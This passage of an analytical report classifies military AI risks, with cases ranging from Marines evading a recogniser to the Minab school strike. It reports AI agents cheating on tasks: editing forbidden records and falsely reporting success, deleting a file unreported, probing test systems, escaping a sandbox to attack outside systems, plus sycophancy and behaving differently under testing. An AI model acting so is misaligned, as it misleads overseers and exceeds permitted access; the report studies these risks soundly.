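The exercise rated technical and human failures on the same scale, but the team drew the scenarios from its own knowledge and the ratings were judgements. Kroll and Berzins are sceptical of the framework even in its original field, writing that such tools "are not known to improve outcomes". NIST has since published a separate framework for AI, with four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

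Slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, present the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). They call comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components and propose that evaluators describe a system's abilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they have tested. The Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds adversarial testing, safeguards that operate while the system runs, and certification for particular tasks.

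Those guidebooks cover tests during development. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, when typical users try a system in realistic conditions and crew errors are most likely to appear. According to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging".

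However well risk is measured, someone still has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have never agreed on risk thresholds for AI and that technology companies are setting weaker ones of their own instead. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life. They believe engineers should estimate the risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it.

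They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to approve a recogniser merely because it makes fewer errors than soldiers, but a commander choosing between the recogniser and a tired soldier with binoculars still has to compare them.

### Remedies that work against each other

MIL-STD-882E warns that a measure designed for one discipline may create hazards in another. Adversarial training, for example, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Updating a recogniser often helps against new attacks, and the TAID Working Group recommends it. But each update makes the previous safety tests less reliable, and operators who had learned where the old version failed must learn where the new one does.

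Extra warnings can overload the people they are supposed to help. In 2009 a train on the Washington Metro hit a stationary one, killing nine people. An alarm had reported a faulty track circuit at that spot, but Kroll and Berzins note that dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week. A monitor that reports every unfamiliar image could overload a drone crew in the same way. With a higher threshold, the monitor would give fewer warnings but miss more of the cases it was built to catch.

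Openness about data causes a similar conflict. When developers can't remove a known bias from a system, the TAID Working Group suggests publishing the training data so that others can judge it. For a military recogniser, that would give an enemy the information that inversion and membership attacks try to extract. The group acknowledges that even collecting the data in one place for an audit makes it an easier target. But secrecy is also risky, because operators can't allow for a weakness they don't know about.

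Governments face the same choice when they publish test results to build confidence. Suppose an air force tells a neighbouring country that its drones recognise vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 60 per cent in snow. If a drone hits the wrong vehicle in a snowstorm, the neighbour has some reason to believe it was an accident. But the neighbour also learns to move its tanks when it snows. Brown and Cox describe attackers who wait until their chance of success is high enough, and such an attacker can use the published figures to decide when to act.

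Disclosure can also deter. Brown and Cox note that a defender who reveals strong defences may persuade an attacker not to try. In their ports example, an attacker who can find out whether each attack would work attacks only when sure of success, which happens 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who has to guess always attacks, choosing port B, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Brown and Cox argue that the defender is safest in the first case because an attack is less likely, but a successful attack is more likely. Publishing evidence of a strong defence is therefore much safer than publishing a list of weak points.

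An independent inspector might provide some reassurance without revealing the details. Kroll and Berzins note that pilots don't need to understand the safety case for their aircraft if they can trust the process that approved it. An air force could similarly tell its neighbour how it tests its drones and let an inspector confirm the results, while keeping the error rates for each kind of weather secret. The neighbour would have to trust the inspector, which may be difficult when relations are tense and reassurance matters most. The air force's own crews would still need the full figures.

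## Cases that fit more than one category or none

Investigators can classify an accident by asking whether an adversary caused the failure, whether the system performed within its limits, and whether the operator relied on it appropriately. Some cases are hard to classify even when investigators know all the facts. Many of these have two causes, as the Patriot shootings did, and an army can record both. The scheme has a gap only where no definition covers a case, or where the best-fitting category leads engineers to the wrong remedy.

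### Marines under a cardboard box

DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to give infantry squads AI to help them make decisions in combat. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test with US Marines in California. *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, describes a less formal test. As Business Insider retells it, a DARPA team spent six days training a robot's software with a group of Marines, who then invented a game. They put the robot in a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked holding branches from a fir tree. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the robot detected none of the eight.

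*Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that Marines who had spent six days with the robot worked out that they could get past software built to identify humans by not looking human. They did this without calculating anything, which shows how little an opponent may need. However, one game with eight players doesn't give an error rate, and the story rests on a single book.

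The Marines meant to cause the misses, so this is a security risk under the intent test. But they exploited ordinary brittleness, and the software might also have missed a shopkeeper innocently carrying a large box across the traffic circle. Whether it performed within its limits depends on whether anyone had written down that it recognised only people who were upright and in plain view.

Puscas defines evasion attacks as changes to a system's inputs that are so subtle that people don't notice them. A moving cardboard box is not subtle. The adversarial patches that researchers calculated for aircraft aren't subtle either, although they took far more work. For a commander, it matters less how much work went into a disguise than whether it would also fool a person:

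| Disguise | Does it also fool a person? | What would help the defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Netting over a truck** | Usually | Another kind of sensor, such as radar |
| **A moving box with a Marine inside** | No | Someone watching the video |
| **A pattern calculated against the recogniser** | Usually not | Someone watching the video, or retraining on such patterns |
| **Military insignia on a civilian bus** | Possibly | Other information, such as where the bus came from |

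Camouflage netting is the hardest of these to classify as an attack on AI, because the enemy would also use it against human observers. Software that misses a well-hidden truck may be doing as well as anyone could. The danger is then that an officer takes "no trucks detected" to mean that no trucks are there, which is a human–machine interaction risk.

In Puscas's second version of the bus scenario, the bus carries painted military insignia. The paint exploits something the software learned correctly, since military vehicles do carry insignia. It also raises a legal question that the box does not. Puscas cites the customary rule that ruses of war are lawful as long as they don't break another rule of humanitarian law. A Marine hiding under a box endangers mainly the Marine, whereas insignia on a bus invite an attack on the passengers. The security category includes both kinds of deception,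 so a government that accused its neighbour of "attacking our AI" would still have to specify which kind it meant. The category's definition also calls such attacks "malicious", which doesn't fit lawful camouflage.

Camouflage fits both categories rather than falling into a gap between them, so the army needs the remedies for both. Engineers can add examples of boxes and somersaults to the training data, as they would for snow. They should then have the Marines test the system again, because somebody will try a trick that the new data doesn't cover.

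### A flaw that an opponent discovers

In Puscas's example of reward hacking, a recogniser learns to circle one truck and detect it repeatedly, which is a safety failure. If such a system flew on a drone and an enemy scout noticed the circling, the enemy could exploit this by parking an old truck in a field, waiting for the drone to start circling it and moving a column along another road.

The scout's discovery changes neither the drone's software nor the operator's reliance on it. The only change is that the enemy can now exploit the flaw, which makes it a vulnerability. The army may not have known that anyone was watching.

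The drone's old failure rate is now useless as well. If the drone used to get stuck on two flights in 100, because it rarely came across a lone truck, the army might reasonably have left the repair for next year's update. Once the enemy leaves a truck beneath every patrol route, the drone could get stuck on most flights. The repair is then urgent, but the drone's maintenance record doesn't show this.

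Puscas anticipates cases like this, citing an interview with the policy researcher Helen Toner for the point that robustness and cybersecurity problems often overlap. Her scheme can handle them because it classifies risks, and one flaw can create two risks. But an army that assigns each flaw to one office can miss the security risk if its safety team doesn't tell the security team about the flaw.

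An army could ask of every known flaw whether an opponent could create the conditions that trigger it, or wait for them. For example, an opponent could park a truck to trigger one flaw, or delay an advance until it snows to exploit another. Waiting for proof that the enemy knows about a flaw would be a poor rule, since the army may get that proof by losing a battle.

### False alarms staged to wear out a crew

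Suppose air-defence software watches a stretch of border and raises eight alarms in an ordinary month, four for real attacks and four for harmless aircraft. The enemy then starts sending cheap drones towards the border and turning them back before they cross. These cause 72 more alarms, so only four of the 80 alarms are now for real attacks. After three weeks of broken sleep, the crew switches the software off, and the enemy attacks.

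Nobody tampered with the software, and it detected approaching aircraft as intended, including every real attack, until the crew turned it off. The crew may also have acted reasonably. If missing an attack does 100 times as much harm as responding to an alarm, the crew should keep responding, because a one-in-20 chance of losing 100 is worse on average than a certain loss of one. But if each response uses up a scarce missile and does a tenth as much harm as a missed attack, ignoring an alarm would be better on average.

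An adversary clearly caused the outcome, which suggests a security risk under the intent test. But Puscas defines security risks as attacks that derail how a system learns and acts, and here the system learned and acted normally. The closest match is an attack on availability, since the army has lost the use of its software. But Puscas describes such attacks as making the machine-learning component run slowly or stop, whereas here a person stopped it.

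Human–machine interaction risks cover inadequate use, but that term fits poorly when a crew's distrust was justified. The case also fits poorly in the grid's unnamed cell, where an adversary makes a person fail, because a reasonable decision isn't a failure. The scheme therefore has a small gap. Puscas comes close to filling it with the painted-bus scenario, in which operators switch off their recognition software, and she cites research on how false alarms discourage operators from relying on such software. In that scenario, though, the paint had fooled the software first, whereas staged alarms can work against software that makes no mistakes.

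Misclassifying the problem could lead to the wrong repair. If the army blames the crew's distrust, it may train crews to respond to every alarm, and the enemy can then use decoys to tire the crews or use up their missiles. Security engineers who look for an intruder in the software will find nothing and may close the case. The useful evidence is the pattern of the alarms, such as a tenfold rise in one month and drones that keep turning back at the same distance.

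An officer who recognised the pattern could tell the crew that the enemy was staging the alarms, add a sensor that distinguishes cheap drones from dangerous aircraft, and require a commander's approval before anyone switched the system off. An enemy would gain a lot from provoking an order like the one the US Air Force issued in 2003, which sidelined the Army's Patriot batteries after friendly-fire accidents.

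### A model that tells commanders what they want to hear

The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary of an article by its researcher Jonathan Kwik, gives the example of an officer who asks a language model whether a target is clear of civilians. The answer is yes, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. This fault is sycophancy, which Kwik's article, *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), describes as a tendency to match the user's views or preferences even when the user is wrong.

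Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken, involves no adversary. The Asser Institute traces it to training, in which a model picks up people's habit of affirming one another and then gets better ratings for answers that match the rater's beliefs. If raters preferred the agreeable answer to a mistaken user in 55 of 100 pairs, even that slight preference would push the model towards agreeing with mistakes. This is a specification problem, because the developers wanted useful answers but rewarded the ones raters liked.

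A sycophantic model that agrees with an officer's mistaken view poses both a safety risk and a human–machine interaction risk, because the harm comes through the officer trusting the answer more than it deserves. The two risks are unusually hard to separate in this case. An image recogniser may mistake a bus for a truck whatever its operator believes, so an operator who doubts the label may catch the error. A sycophantic model is most likely to be wrong when the officer is already wrong, and the officer then has no reason to doubt it.

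Suppose an officer who judges a building empty is right 70 per cent of the time, and an independent tool is right 90 per cent of the time. If the tool agrees with the officer, the chance that the building is empty rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95 per cent. A model that always agrees adds no information, so the chance remains 70 per cent, but an officer who mistakes the model for the independent tool will feel 95 per cent sure.

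Research on civilians suggests that this false confidence is real. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default replies had much the same effect on people as confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". It also reports Wharton research in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It is not yet known how strongly either effect would appear in a headquarters, where several officers may read the same answer and disagree about it.

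The usual tests can miss sycophancy. Accuracy tests that use neutrally worded questions don't give the model a belief to agree with. Experiments on reliance, such as the aircraft task given to West Point cadets, fix in advance which advice will be wrong, so the advice can't depend on what the participant thinks. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticise the field for not studying how people perceive the answers. A better military test would give the same evidence to officers who start with opposite views, let them question the model in their own words, and compare the answers and the officers' decisions.

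Investigators who call the false "clear" a case of over-reliance will blame the officer for a fault that the developers trained into the model, while those who call it a safety failure may wait for the developers to fix it. Kwik argues that design alone can never remove sycophancy completely, so users need training too. He expects sycophancy to worsen officers' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust the software too much in the long term. These arguments are theoretical, but the simplest precautions don't depend on them. Officers can learn to ask "Who is in the building?" instead of "Confirm that the building is empty", or have a colleague who doesn't know their opinion ask the question.

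### A model that cheats without an attacker

Suppose an army has 100 trucks, 80 of them fit for duty, and tells a language-model agent to raise that number to 90 by ordering parts and scheduling repairs. The army forbids the agent to edit inspection records, but the agent changes the records of ten broken trucks and reports success. The UK's AI Security Institute would call this cheating, which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach a goal by a shortcut. The label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive, but with or without that intent, a commander who relies on the report would plan for 90 working trucks when only 80 work.

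The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives current cheating rates for 20 models working on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent. In one of the 25 scenarios, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

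The estimates are too rough for small differences in rank to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by this imprecision.

All five models that AISI checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set limits. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One task was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

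If cases are sorted by cause, all of this belongs under safety, because no outsider attacked and no developer wanted the agent to cheat. Puscas lists reward hacking among unintended failures, and NIST also traces it to training. However, the truck-counting drone broke no rule, because nobody had told it not to circle, while the agent in the inspection example did what its instructions expressly forbade.

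Forbidding cheating more firmly only partly prevents it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest warning, which listed the banned behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test.

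Unlike a hazard such as snow, these models responded to the repair by looking for another way in, as an intruder would. Suitable defences come from security: narrow permissions, records that the agent can't edit, and monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. An army that classified cheating as an ordinary unintended failure might only add training examples and clearer instructions. The scheme has a gap here, because the cause belongs to one category and much of the remedy to another. Gray Swan puts cheating under "loss of control", a category separate from both security and human–AI interaction.

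The behaviour could stay under safety while engineers borrow defences from security. This would avoid adding a category, but safety engineers would have to treat their own software as a possible intruder, and their methods for counting errors don't prepare them for that.

The gap matters between organisations as well as within them. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same incident was a security breach for Hugging Face and a failure of its own system for OpenAI. Such a difference could be dangerous between two hostile states. If a government's agent broke into its neighbour's military network, the government would have to insist that nobody had ordered the attack, which would be even harder to believe than a claim that a surveillance drone had strayed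 across a border.

None of these rates can be taken as the rate in military use. They vary widely with the task, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites one test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. They also come from tasks where testers can check the result. Drinkall points out that military planning rarely has a single correct answer, so a plan that only appears to meet its goal would be harder to detect. AISI names military decision-making among the fields where unintended actions could do the most harm. Models may also behave differently when people are testing them, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports for judgements about war.

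Developers can't always supply the missing evidence. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not tell how the armed forces used it. Company officials learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the January raid into Venezuela. The results also don't apply to many other military systems, such as a recogniser that only labels images and so can't edit an inspection record.

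For an army that does want agents, the tests suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference and that a written prohibition is not enough to prevent cheating. If just the lowest rate in the tests, 0.8 per cent, carried over to an army that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day, there would be 80 cases of cheating a day to find, and the army couldn't rely on the agents to report them.

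## The Minab school strike and the dispute over its cause

The public doesn't know enough to classify the American strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, because the US military has not released its findings. Staged alarms and cheating agents, by contrast, are hard to classify even when investigators know exactly what happened.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school at around 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* puts the number of pupils present at about 260. US forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next door. Critics quickly suspected AI, which the military was using to plan strikes faster than before, but officials told reporters that people had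 probably made the mistake.

### What is known about the strike

Reported death tolls are fairly close, but the number of children killed is less certain. On 11 March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who put the toll at 175 or more. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. A 13 July letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children.

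The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found it was. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war uses, and a verified video shows one hitting the base beside the school. President Trump had blamed Iran on 7 March. In July, he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted there could ever be "a conclusive report".

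The same inquiry traced the mistake to old data. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them. The New York Times found that the watchtowers were gone, and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had a website. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. CENTCOM officers used that data to create the strike coordinates.

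Since April 2026, CENTCOM has had the report of an investigation led by a general from outside the command. Cohen quotes a US official who blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. CNN's sources were more suspicious and said that commanders had never ordered the usual final review of a strike, in which DIA analysts examine all the available intelligence. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In a letter of 8 October, published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026), House members complained that the Pentagon had still neither released the findings nor accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous accounts of an inquiry that has not been published.

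### How the old label survived

According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by the Los Angeles Times and summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst noted this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, the MIDB. Others reviewed the site several times without updating the database. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

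CNN added on 7 July that commanders had received warnings about outdated intelligence. Yuan's (2026) Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, gives the most detailed account. Both the MIDB and MARS indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two of CNN's three sources said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts had time to update only the most urgent records, such as those for missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces. The alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

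The two reports can both be true. One describes an analyst's note about this particular site that never reached commanders, and the other describes warnings about old records in general that did. A commander could have known that many records were out of date without knowing that one of them covered a site that was now a school.

The age of the imagery may not fully explain the strike. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the separate entrance, so if planners used one, someone either misread it or didn't look closely. CNN's sources instead described some target information as a decade old. If the inquiry found that planners had relied on an image from before the fence went up, a newer image might have been enough to prevent the strike.

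Updating the records of launchers and aircraft first made sense for protecting American troops, because those targets move. But a fixed building's use can change, so leaving its record until last is safe only if nobody may attack the building until an analyst has checked it. The New York Times also reports that Iran's navy had become a top target in this war, although the DIA had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea. Evidently, updating the records of naval sites had not become a higher priority when attacking those sites did.

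The military hasn't published the numbers needed to tell whether there was time to check everything. If 1,000 records needed checking, each check took two hours, and 50 analysts worked ten hours a day, the work would have taken four days. The senators' letter says that the administration spent weeks planning the war, so on these assumptions the analysts could have checked everything if they had started earlier.

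### What the Maven Smart System did

The US military's main software for planning strikes in the war was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to attack it, including which munitions to use. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), this can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them.

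Accounts differ on what the language model Claude did in this work. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The New York Times reports that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could all be accurate if "suggested" meant picking entries from an existing list. If Claude proposed new sites, The New York Times's account is wrong or incomplete.

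Even the highest estimate doesn't show that Claude or Maven suggested the school. Staff could have taken the site straight from the old target list and used Maven only to choose a missile. Maven could also have ranked the site highly without having found it. The published reports don't establish which of these happened, if either did. In March, CENTCOM declined to tell reporters whether AI had played any part.

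### Human error, bad data or too little checking

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti, who makes this case most fully, writes that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, selected in advance from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the target in the day or two before the strike.

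A precedent from 1999 involved no modern AI. The CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the American strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

This precedent shows that old data and a missed check are enough to cause such a strike. It doesn't rule out a role for AI in Minab. Much of Albergotti's account describes how targeting normally works, not what the records of this strike contain. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare satellite images or search the internet for a school. However, The New Arab reports that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but the information never reached the target database. If so, better detection alone would not have prevented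 the strike.

An AI system may also have relied on the wrong record. Maven might have received a record marked "naval base", ranked the site and proposed a strike without any software fault. Puscas includes careless handling of data among the causes of malfunction, so this would count as a safety risk. Unlike a recogniser that fails in snow, the model could rank every record correctly and still recommend a school as a target. Training it on more images would not help, but connecting the analyst's tool to the database might. If no AI system used the record, the error was in an ordinary database and falls outside the three categories, which cover only AI.

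The third explanation is that planners produced targets faster than people could check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led Project Maven, told Albergotti that militaries risk relying too heavily on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review". The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. If Maven made it possible to hit that many targets but the number of reviewers stayed the same, it could have contributed to the school strike even if it never suggested the school as a target.

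The New York Times calls the Guards' navy a top target, so the speed of planning may have mattered less in Minab than its critics suppose. Suppose an older process could prepare 200 strikes a day and a newer one 1,000, and planners worked down a list in order of priority. They would reach a site ranked 700th on the fourth day with the older process but on the first day with the newer one, and the extra days might have given an analyst time to notice the school. They would reach a site ranked 50th on the first day with either process.

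CNN's account also doesn't fit well with automation bias. Officers who ignored an automated warning relied too little on the software, even if they relied too much on the old record. If they understood the warning but decided that speed mattered more, they knowingly accepted a risk rather than misjudging the software, and that doesn't clearly fit any of Puscas's categories. CNN's sources described pressure from Pentagon leaders who wanted targets quickly, which could have happened with any software.

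No published report suggests that anyone tampered with the database, so there is no evidence of a security risk. The evidence so far best supports the explanation that people and organisations failed to check and correct old data. It does not support the claim that AI selected the school, but it does not rule out that AI played some part in the strike.

### Whether "human error" can be separated from the system

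Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, rejects the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake". The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes CENTCOM officers creating coordinates without checking the DIA's data against current images or intelligence. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to proceed with such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams.

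The criticism from these lawyers and campaigners extends beyond one person's mistake. Human Rights Watch says US forces had built up safeguards in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on civilians near a target. It argues that the use of outdated information suggests those safeguards broke down. According to the House members' letter, CENTCOM's staff for preventing civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time employee. An officer working without that help, from a database that omits a colleague's correction, is more likely to make a mistake, so on this view "human error" describes only the last step in the failure.

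Attributing every mistake to the system, however, would let a commander ignore a clear warning and then blame the software, the database or the budget. Shanahan, though worried about over-reliance on machines, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The fact that AI was part of the system also proves little about AI, because software can pass on an error that came from elsewhere, and replacing the software would not correct it.

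The law offers a way to consider both. Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation is a war crime if an individual commits it deliberately or recklessly, and that investigators should ask what those responsible knew or should have known. The answer depends partly on the system's design, because commanders could hardly have read a note in a tool that was not linked to their database, but they could have acted on a warning in the platform they were using. The database fault might therefore excuse one officer but not another.

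### What would decide between the explanations

Each explanation points to different people and repairs, and different records would support it:

| Explanation | Who would bear most of the blame | What to repair | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People failed to correct or check the target** | Analysts and officers responsible for the record | More targeting staff and compulsory checks | The site came from the old list, and no AI system ranked or proposed it |
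| **An AI system relied on the old record** | Those who maintained the database or connected Maven to it | Links between tools, and expiry dates on records | Maven's logs show that it proposed or ranked the site as a naval target |
| **Speed and volume crowded out checking** | Those who set the pace and designed the work | A limit on strikes to the number staff can check | AI increased the number of targets, and reviewers had too little time for this one |
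| **Commanders accepted a known risk** | Those who bypassed the warnings | Discipline, and strict rules on who may override a warning | Records show who saw the warning, what it told them and why they went ahead |

More than one explanation could be right, and their effects could multiply, as they did for the recogniser with a hurried operator. Hurried checking does more harm when records are wrong, because it can miss errors that a proper check would catch. Repairs could also fail for the same reason as the original safeguards. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd. This could well have caught the school, which had been online for years. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already ignored one set of automated warnings, so a new set would need a rule that blocks a strike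 until a person resolves the problem.

According to The Decoder, it is also unclear whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. If staff vetted the site and still missed the school, making vetting compulsory would not be enough to prevent similar errors.

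In a letter dated 24 July, Senator Kaine asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). The letter also asked why the school stayed on the target list after American intelligence had warned that it "should be removed". This warning goes further than Bloomberg's account, in which the analyst noted only that the site had changed. The wording matters because a reviewer might reasonably overlook a vague remark about new walls, but not a request to take a school off a target list.

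Service members involved in the strike may be able to answer some of these questions, and investigators have already interviewed them. CNN's sources said in July that CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the service members said.

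## Other classifications and the case against these three

Puscas's categories sort risks by cause, and they don't clearly cover one possible explanation of the Minab strike, that commanders knowingly accepted the risk of using old records. Researchers who start from a different question use different categories, some of which could cover such a case.

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, sorts risks by what is at stake. Ethical and legal risks concern the law of war, accountability, human dignity and human rights. Operational risks concern whether a system does what its commanders intend, and strategic risks concern national aims such as avoiding nuclear war.

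*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, sorts risks by whether they arise during design, training and testing, at first deployment, or later, as institutions come to depend on the system. Slattery and colleagues also record timing in their database, along with who caused each risk and with what intent.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and near misses. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because people use it in the wrong setting.

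The shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003 shows how differently these schemes treat the same accident:

| Classification | What it asks | Where the Tornado belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Puscas | What caused the failure? | Safety, because the software mislabelled the aircraft, and human–machine interaction, because a poorly prepared crew believed it |
| Morgan and colleagues | What is at stake? | Operational, with a further question of who is accountable |
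| Janjeva and colleagues | When did the risk arise? | All three stages: missile criteria in design, missing codes and equipment in deployment, and fading skills over the years |
| Slattery and colleagues | Who caused it, with what intent, and when? | Unintentional, but the cause and timing depend on which fault an account emphasises |
| Hoffmann | How did the harm come about? | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

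### Telling causes apart

RAND's group of operational risks includes too much and too little trust, hacking and poisoned data, and accidents, so it covers all three of Puscas's categories. An army couldn't tell from the label "operational" whether it needed programmers, security engineers or instructors. Morgan and colleagues were writing for senior leaders, who may need only an overview of the main dangers, and they accept that many risks fit more than one group.

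Sorting risks by the stage at which they arise is more useful for deciding where to intervene. The US Army could have narrowed Patriot's missile criteria long before the crew reached Kuwait, when a mistake would only have meant a failed test. But sorting by stage doesn't separate accidents from attacks, which an army has to respond to differently. A tired contractor and a saboteur, for example, can mislabel the same training image.

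Slattery and colleagues do record intent, but they code each risk as its source presents it. They would code the cause as AI if a report blamed Patriot's software, and as human if it blamed the crew. Sources attributed 41 per cent of the risks in the database to AI and 39 per cent to people, and the rest were unclear or had some other cause. These figures are useful for comparing what people have written about AI, but they can't help an investigator decide who was right about the Tornado.

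Three of Hoffmann's mechanisms (AI failures, attacks on AI and failures of human oversight) correspond closely to safety, security and human–machine interaction. This gives Puscas's classification some support, because the two used different evidence. Puscas worked from published research and interviews, while Hoffmann worked from incidents and then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200. The support is weakest for security, because most of the attacks in the incident database were experiments that harmed nobody. The database also depends on what journalists report, so it can't show how common each mechanism is.

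When the evidence on intent is unclear, Hoffmann assumes that the harm was unintentional. That is a reasonable convention for a researcher, but a government may well assume the opposite when a neighbouring country's drone has just hit one of its buses.

### Harm without a failure

Puscas's three technology categories cover only risks from systems that are flawed, attacked or handled badly by their users. The rival schemes also cover harm from systems that work. Morgan and colleagues describe software good enough to find all of an adversary's nuclear launchers. The adversary could no longer count on striking back after an attack, so in a crisis it might fire first. Improving the software would increase this danger. Puscas could list the result under escalation, but its cause fits none of the three technology categories.

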